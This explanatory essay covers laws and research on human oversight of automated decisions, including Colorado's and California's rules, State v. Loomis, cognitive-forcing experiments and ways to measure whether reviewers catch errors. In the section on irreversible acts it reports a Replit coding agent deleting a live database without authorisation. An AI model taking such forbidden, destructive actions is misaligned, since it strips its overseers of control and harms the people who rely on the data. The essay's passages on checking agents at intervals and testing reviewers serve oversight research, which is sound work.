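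These duties apply only if a tool's influence on the decision can be proved, which is hard, so the attorney general adopted rules in November 2026 that make it easier to establish. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the central provision. If a tool produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, the state presumes that the tool materially influenced the decision.

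The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence. In the rules' example, a hiring manager who interviews candidates and studies their work can probably rebut the presumption if there is evidence of that review, but a manager who picks the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't. When a rejected applicant asks for a human review, the employer must finish it within 45 days, without help from AI.

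The law has large gaps. It excludes technology used for fraud prevention, so a benefits office's fraud score might fall outside it even though the law covers public benefits. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to give notice and offer review, usually after allowing the company 60 days to fix the violation.

The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the earlier law in April 2026. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court blocked enforcement of that law later that month. In early December, Staney reported that enforcement was still on hold until two weeks after the judge rules.

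### California's higher threshold

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under its privacy law, apply from the same day. They cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision on that basis (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

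California regulators had started with a broader definition. The National Law Review reports complaints that it could have covered spreadsheets, calculators and tools that merely assist people. The final version avoids that, but it also leaves out some cases in which AI does much of the deciding. The analysts in the coin-flip trial would probably pass California's test because they understood the agent's work and could have rejected its proposals, yet the agent's preference settled most of their methodological decisions.

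When a business is covered, however, California often lets people opt out of the automated process before the decision, which Colorado doesn't. The business doesn't have to allow this if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes another exception for hiring tools that only assess whether someone can do the job, if the tools work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate.

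### Courts and health insurers

American courts have set their own test for sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge referred to his high risk score from a program called COMPAS and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the score because the company that made the program kept its method secret.

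In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and ruled that judges may consider risk scores. But a score may not determine the sentence, and judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own, and reports that contain scores must carry written warnings about the scores' limits. The court also allowed judges to use a score when considering whether a defendant could safely be supervised in the community. It is hard to see how a judge could do that without letting the score affect the choice between prison and probation.

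The trial judge in Loomis's case had said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Whether the score changed the sentence is the right question, but a judge's own answer isn't very good evidence, because a judge swayed by the score could sincerely have said the same thing. The judge may still well have been right, since there were other reasons for a long sentence.

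California's rule for health insurance is simpler. Under the Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, and they must consider the individual patient's circumstances. AI can still help to approve care, so the law requires a human for the decisions that could harm the patient most.

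It is easier to check who signed a denial than how much a prediction influenced it, but a signature requirement is also easier to meet without a human making the decision. At UnitedHealth, for example, a physician could sign every denial even if nH Predict's estimate had largely determined the length of care.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose a company advertises for a bookkeeper and buys match scores from an outside supplier. Marta applies and scores 38 out of 100. The recruiter sees the score, reads Marta's CV for three minutes and rejects her, leaving no notes. The recruiter is trained to use the software and can interview anyone she likes. Over the past year she has rejected 95% of applicants who scored below 50 and 80% of those who scored higher.

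| Law | What the result depends on | Marta's case |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, following SCHUFA | Whether the company draws strongly on the score | Unclear, but the 95% rejection rate helps Marta |
| Article 22, following the Uber ruling | Whether the recruiter's role was more than symbolic | Unclear without records of what she did |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the system's design lets her understand and override it | Applies from December 2027, whoever decided |
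| Colorado | Whether she saw the score, then whether the company can prove an independent review | Presumed influence, and no notes to rebut it |
| California | Whether she understood the score, analysed it with other information and had authority | Probably a human decision, so the rules don't apply |

Marta would therefore probably get an explanation in Colorado and could ask for a review there, but she would get neither under California's rules. In Europe she could argue that "almost all" low-scoring applicants were rejected. However, most of the others were rejected too, as most job applicants are. The rejection rate was 95% for low scorers and 80% for the others, a difference of only 15 percentage points. Marta's lawyer could reply that low scorers had a 5% chance of getting through, compared with 20% for the others. Neither comparison shows how much of the difference is due to the score,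 since low scorers may also have weaker CVs.

If the recruiter never saw applications that scored below 50, the laws would largely lead to the same result. Software would have rejected Marta with no human involvement, so California's rules would cover the decision, and Article 22 would apply unless the company could use an exception. Colorado's law would cover it too, because the score would have determined the outcome. If instead the recruiter rejected Marta before anyone looked at the score, none of these laws would treat the decision as the software's. The laws differ when a person looks at both the score and the evidence, which is probably what happens in most workplaces that use such tools.

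The company could find out how much the score influences the recruiter by hiding it from her for a random sample of applicants and comparing her decisions with and without it, but none of these laws requires this test.

### The argument over Colorado's rules

Business groups think Colorado's law covers too much. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, pointed out that the law's threshold is far lower than California's. It asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI falls outside the law when a human keeps full authority. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, wanted the same result when a qualified person meaningfully considers the output.

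They got part of what they wanted. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invited comments on two versions of the standard. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, judged that the second version would make it easier for companies to argue that their tools weren't covered. The October draft used the second version.

The US Chamber of Commerce still objected to the state's draft presumption that an output influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker had seen it and the outcome was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on the Chamber's behalf that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption would also apply to a trained recruiter who reached the same conclusion for her own reasons. The more accurate the tool and the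 recruiter, the more often they would agree and the presumption would apply. Crenshaw adds that the presumption goes beyond the statute, which requires that the output actually affect the outcome, and that companies will have less reason to pay for human review if it doesn't exempt them from the law.

The point about causation is correct. The adopted wording that Staney quotes doesn't answer it either, since that wording depends on whether the employer saw the output, and seeing a score proves even less than seeing it and agreeing. But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence. Marta can't know what the recruiter read or for how long, while the company can record this cheaply. The statute also expressly allows the attorney general to adopt presumptions about material influence. A company that pays for careful review and records it has a good chance of rebutting the presumption,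 so companies still have a reason to pay for that review.

Mistakes in Marta's favour also place a fairly small burden on the company. Suppose a company rejects 10,000 applicants a year and the score changed the result for 3,000 of them. If it treats all 10,000 as covered, it sends 7,000 unnecessary explanations. If 2% of all those rejected ask for a human review and each review takes 20 minutes, that is about 67 hours of work a year. If applicants had to prove influence themselves, hardly any of the 3,000 would learn that they had missed an interview because of a score. These mistakes would be more serious if the presumption made the decision illegal, as Article 22 can, or if it proved discrimination, which it doesn't. The Chamber fairly complains that Colorado hasn't published its own estimate of the costs.

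Crenshaw also asks the state to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria written by people, such as eligibility cutoffs, because they exercise no discretion. That would be a mistake, because such tools can still do serious harm. Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud using MiDAS, a system that followed fixed rules.

The rules also have the opposite weakness. The privacy group EPIC complains that companies can still avoid responsibility, which is plausible because the rebuttal depends mostly on how the person reviewed the case, and even a thorough reviewer can be influenced by the AI. In the coin-flip trial, even an analyst who had prepared a detailed plan changed it at the agent's urging. If an employer showed that someone like this had time, expertise, authority and plenty of other information, it might well rebut the presumption even though the AI had changed the result.

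### Do these requirements legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green makes a more basic criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require some form of human oversight and found that most assume people can do things the evidence suggests they can't, such as reliably noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Such policies may do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed system and point to the human reviewer as the safeguard. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer.

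Before an agency used an algorithm for a decision, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

*Loomis* fits his criticism well. The court had doubts about COMPAS but responded with warnings and left judges to use the scores properly. It had no evidence that warnings would change how judges used them.

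The best reply is that even poor oversight can prevent harm, and that dropping the requirement wouldn't make agencies drop the system. In Michigan, fraud findings in which staff took part were wrong about half as often as fully automatic ones. Even if other differences between the cases explain part of that gap, a claimant would have good reason to prefer the process with staff. When they could open the original records, the child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania also did much better than one would expect from Green's argument. Oversight laws also give people grounds to sue. Uber's drivers won because Article 22 existed and the company couldn't show that its reviewers had done enough.

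This reply is a reason to keep a right to human review, but not to treat the reviewer's presence as proof that a system is safe. Colorado's rules partly meet Green's objection, because an employer has to prove that a review was real. But the employer only has to show that the recruiter had the time and information to judge Marta's application, not that its recruiters can tell when a score is wrong.

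## Safeguards and the evidence on whether they work

A recruiter with plenty of time and information may still accept a wrong score if she sees it before forming her own view. The obvious remedy is to have her judge the case first. This is the best-known form of cognitive forcing, and it has worked better in some experiments than in others.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors used cognitive forcing, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis, before AI advice was common. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of it with AI. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds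 for it, or make their own choice before seeing it and then decide whether to change that choice.

People in these last three groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion immediately, but they still followed some when they would have done better alone. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the procedures that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. In the chatbot puzzle experiments, people who enjoy such thinking less deferred more to the chatbot, so cognitive forcing may be least helpful to the people who are most likely to defer.

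Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing procedures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judging first helps when a system breaks down. The 48 participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students, and only 23% were experienced doctors.

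The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. In the first block, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided. Answering before seeing the AI's answer didn't help overall. In the last block, participants who answered first scored 52.08%, against 64.58% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers of those who answered first were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so they were giving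 up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones.

The 12.5-point gap doesn't establish that judging first does harm. Scores varied so much within each group of 24 that a gap this large in one block would arise by chance about 9% of the time. But the result makes a large benefit in that block unlikely. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and 37.5% did when asked directly whether the system had changed.

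The advertised accuracy may explain much of this. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree about a recording, she should conclude that the AI is right six times out of seven. But if the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%, she is right four times out of five when they disagree. Making her listen more carefully doesn't correct her belief about the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest a similar explanation, because participants lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the system.

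The trial has several limits. Almost half of the participants had no professional experience, though experience made no difference to the results. Participants heard recordings without meeting a patient or seeing other clinical information. The AI got worse quickly and in the same order for everyone, while a real fault might be subtler or come and go. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so it is unclear how much the mismatch contributed to that block's result. Fatigue and time pressure, which were absent from the laboratory, would probably make a fault harder to notice.

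Keeping a record of doctors' first judgments could still help a hospital find the fault. If doctors are right 80% of the time, they will disagree with a 90% accurate AI in 26% of cases and with a 50% accurate AI in 50%. A doctor who classifies ten recordings would see about three disagreements with the more accurate AI and five with the less accurate one, a difference that is easy to miss. A hospital that pooled 240 first judgments would see about 62 disagreements with the former and 120 with the latter. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to notice such changes.

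Judging first takes extra time on every case. In a benefits office, the ministry would have to pay more in wages or claimants would wait longer. The office could limit the extra time by requiring staff to judge first on only a random tenth of files, which would be enough for monitoring.

### Changing what people see

An AI system can also organise the evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared this evidence-only support with recommendations. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and asked whether a theme was present. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. One group had no AI, and another explored the evidence without a recommendation. The other three groups got a recommendation, one on its own, one with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one with tools for exploring alternatives.

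The five groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy, but equal accuracy can conceal a change in how much evidence people want before they say yes. Signal detection theory measures this separately. If H is the share of true cases that a person accepts, F is the share of false cases she accepts, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, then

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

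Suppose two benefits officers each review 100 fraudulent claims and 100 honest ones.

| | Frauds caught | Honest claimants accused | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 70 | 10 | 80% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Second officer | 90 | 30 | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

The officers are equally good at telling fraud from honesty, but the second needs less evidence and accuses three times as many honest people.

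In the experiment, people without AI were cautious, with a threshold of about 1.16. A plain recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and one with tools for exploring alternatives by 0.21. Evidence-only support lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance. Benk and Miller conclude that people keep their own standard of evidence when there is no recommendation. The data don't fully support this, because the margin of error on the 0.09 extends to about 0.21, as large a fall as with a plain recommendation. A lower threshold isn't always bad, since very cautious people miss real cases, but in fraud decisions it would mean more false accusations. People who knew more about the puzzles' subject matter were no better protected against this shift.

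Puzzles took 48.5 seconds each with evidence-only support, compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. If work on benefit files slowed by the same proportion, the office would need 84 officers to do the work of 50, with no gain in accuracy.

Telling people how uncertain the AI is would take less time. But the group that lowered its threshold most, by 0.34, saw both signs of uncertainty and an explanation, and the experiment can't separate their effects. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, an officer can check a note that the March payslip shows wages above the limit by looking at the payslip, which takes less effort than investigating the claim. She would have to do that investigation herself to check a note that the claim resembles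 earlier frauds.

According to IT之家, the researchers who ran the coin-flip trial suggest that agents should present the strongest arguments on both sides or ask for the user's view first. The trial tested neither approach. Asking first is a kind of cognitive forcing, but analysts in the trial who had already taken a side often switched when the agent disagreed.

Some evidence supports showing people more than one answer. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people what they believed about a question, showed them AI-generated data analyses and asked again. Some people saw only one analysis, with an extreme result, while others also saw analyses based on different but defensible choices. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the extreme result. For example, someone who expects an effect of 2, sees a result of 10 and settles on 6 has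 moved halfway.

People who saw several analyses changed their views less and ended up closer to the middle of the range, though they reported more mental effort. Showing nine analyses instead of three added little benefit. Participants who saw one analysis rarely thought of specific alternatives themselves. The method depends on the alternatives being reasonable, because people shift towards the middle of the range they see, wherever the truth lies. Whoever selects the alternatives therefore gains influence. On a question with one right answer, a well-argued case for the wrong one might do more harm than good.

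These methods take up users' attention, and *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes a way to reduce that burden. While an agent works, a panel called Sidecar shows cards with choices the agent has made without instructions, such as which formula to use. The user can read them in time she would otherwise spend waiting.

### Protecting the power to refuse

Even an officer who knows a score is wrong needs a workable way to reject it. Wei and Shu propose four conditions for human authority over military AI. Their conceptual paper doesn't test these conditions, but earlier cases show what can happen without them.

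| Condition | What it requires | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Contestability | Authorised staff can reject an output without disrupting the work | The benefits office, where each rejection takes six minutes |
| Traceability | Staff can see which model, version, data and rules shaped the output | The Dutch tax authority, where officials got no explanation of a risk score |
| Escalation | Unclear or high-consequence cases go to a higher level automatically | The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado and couldn't easily consult anyone |
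| No self-execution | An output can't trigger force or another serious action by itself | The Patriot battery that fired on the F/A-18 in automatic mode |

The buyer would pay for the records that traceability needs, and escalation takes up senior staff's time. If self-execution is ruled out, the soldiers a missile battery protects can die when a missile arrives before anyone approves a launch. Automatic fire, however, puts friendly pilots at risk. A benefits office faces no such emergency, so it has less excuse for stopping payments automatically on the basis of a score.

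An office could meet all four conditions and still have a reviewer who confirms 291 of 300 refusals, because the conditions make it possible for the reviewer to disagree but don't make it likely. The amount of paperwork affects how likely disagreement is. The *Bias in the Loop* experiment, in which rejecting a suggestion took extra work, is good indirect evidence for requiring the same paperwork whether an officer agrees or disagrees.

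Requiring the same paperwork for agreeing with a score as for overriding it needn't take more time overall. Fifty officers who together handle 5,250 files a day and override 3% of the scores spend about 16 hours a day on justifications, at six minutes each. If the office instead asked for a justification in a random 3% of files, chosen after the officer had decided, the total would be the same and overriding would take no longer than agreeing. But the office would lose the written reasons for most overrides, which could make it harder to defend a payment to a claimant who was later found to have committed fraud.

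Protected time means a minimum time per case that managers can't reduce when caseloads rise. The evidence for it is also indirect. Pennsylvania's hotline workers corrected many wrong scores when they had time to read the records, but time pressure in the pathology experiment made errors larger without making automation bias more frequent. Extra time therefore probably helps most when there is more evidence to read. If the office raised its four minutes per file to ten, it would need 125 officers instead of 50. It would need only 65 if the extra time went just to files where the system recommended stopping a payment and those were a fifth of the total. Taxpayers would have to fund the extra posts, and without new money claimants would wait longer.

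An organisation can require a second person's consent for irreversible acts, as the United States does for access to nuclear weapons. Li and colleagues recommend a check before a software agent takes any serious irreversible action. They cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database without authorisation when nobody was supposed to change the code.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether she sees the scores. The original benefits reviewer caught 15% of wrong refusals. A colleague who saw the same scores and independently caught 15% would raise the share caught to only 28%. The independent reviewer, who never saw a score and caught 85%, would raise it to 87%, but she would also block 36 of the 240 correct refusals. The office would then have to pay for a third opinion or pay benefits to people who weren't entitled to them. In an emergency, the delay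 would harm the person waiting for help.

### Finding out whether reviewers catch errors

The value of any review depends on how many errors it catches. Li and colleagues have a formula for how often to check an AI agent during a long task. If each step is correct with probability at least p, provided the earlier ones were, then L steps in a row are all correct with probability at least pᴸ. To keep that figure above a target τ, checks can be at most

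L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

steps apart, where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, that is 13 steps. A task of 100 steps then needs eight checks. If each check corrects 99% of the errors it meets, the chance that any check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. If each corrects only 15%, the same formula gives an upper limit of 98.6%, which guarantees almost nothing.

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure the catch rate. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The benefits office could mix in files in which the score is wrong and the documents show why. To tell whether an officer catches 15% of errors or 85%, the office could assume the higher rate if she catches more than half of the planted ones.

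| Planted errors | She must catch | Chance of mistaking one rate for the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% |
| 3 | 2 | 6.1% |
| 5 | 3 | 2.7% |
| 7 | 4 | 1.2% |

Five files are enough, and at four minutes each they take 20 minutes of her time. With fifty officers, the office should still expect to misjudge one or two of them. Telling a 75% catch rate from an 85% one is much harder. It would take about 170 planted errors to keep the risk of a mistake either way to 5%. The office could get that many by pooling results across its officers, but not from one officer in a week.

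These calculations assume that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The office should also plant errors in both directions, because hotline workers in Pennsylvania and judges in Maryland corrected one kind of mistake better than the other. Planting errors might also improve performance by making errors less rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

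The office would need staff to prepare realistic files and a safeguard so that a missed error never stopped a real payment. The test would also harm officers if managers used the results to punish them. An officer who fears the test may start rejecting correct scores, so the office should also measure how often this happens.

Planted errors can't reveal mistakes nobody has thought of, so the office also needs audits of real decisions. It would learn very little by auditing only overrides, because all nine of the original reviewer's overrides were correct, while 51 of her 291 agreements were wrong. If investigators fully checked 20 random agreements, they would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one error. Michigan did this on a large scale when it reviewed its fraud findings, and it found errors in cases nobody had appealed. The agency pays for such investigations, but most of the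 benefit goes to people who didn't know they could complain or had given up.

Randomised advice, as in the coin-flip trial, measures deference itself. An office can't ethically give officers wrong advice about real claimants at random and then act on the results, but it can hide the score for a random sample of cases or randomise advice in training cases. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) applies the same idea to review, using randomised interventions in AI agents' work to find the points at which reviewing an action may help or harm performance. It tested the method on three benchmarks. Offices might similarly find that some checks correct errors and others spoil correct results.

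### Keeping people able to do without the system

Reviewers can lose the ability to catch errors if they never work without AI. In 2013, after years of increasing cockpit automation, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. The colonoscopy study gives doctors a similar reason to practise unaided, although it didn't show that they had lost skill or test whether practice would restore it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring independent assessments may help preserve skills, although the requirement didn't improve accuracy in their trial.

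Practising without AI can harm patients. In two trials, detection software raised the adenoma detection rate by 9 to 14 percentage points, so doctors who practise without it might miss adenomas in 9 to 14 more patients per 100 examinations. Clinics could reduce this harm by using simulated cases or recorded videos. For scans and benefit files, people can practise by judging each case before they see the AI's answer, so no patient or claimant has to go without the AI's help.

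An organisation also needs to be able to replace its system. Wei and Shu recommend that models share an output format, that the buyer control when updates happen and be able to reverse them, and that the system have a fallback mode for when a model is unavailable. They would ask whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy or withdrew its service. A benefits office could test this by switching suppliers for a week on a sample of files, and by working without any AI for a day. It would have to pay for a second contract and for staff who seem unnecessary most of the time. Being able to change suppliers protects the ministry, but it doesn't give officers any more authority, since the next system's scores could be just as decisive.

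Li and colleagues propose leaving goals and standards to people and requiring a human signature where the rules demand that someone answer for a decision, as in sentencing or approving a safety-critical design. They say the signer must have the evidence, time and power to refuse. Their argument is about authority, and they present no new experimental data.

The benefits office shows why that last requirement matters. Only a person can refuse a claim there, yet she misses 85% of the wrong refusals. At UnitedHealth, physicians signed every denial, yet the company reversed nearly all the admission denials that patients appealed. Where AI is more accurate than people, reserving a decision for people also leads to more errors, which harm patients or claimants. An office can limit this harm by reserving only decisions that go against someone. California, for example, lets AI help approve care but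 requires a clinician to make any decision to deny it.

The remaining option is not to deploy the system. MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation and tried to remove its biases. New biases appeared in a 2023 pilot, and the city dropped the project. It lost the money it had spent on development, but it did not go on to investigate people based on a biased score.

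Refusing a good system can be worse. A country that turned down the AI support tested in Sweden's breast-screening trial would have found about 140 fewer cancers per 100,000 women screened. By contrast, hundreds of American hospitals would have lost little by waiting for an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed two-thirds of cases. A pilot that compares people alone, AI alone and the two together would help an organisation tell which situation it is in. It should run the pilot before it cuts staff, because it can't easily reject the system once it has too few trained people to do the work.
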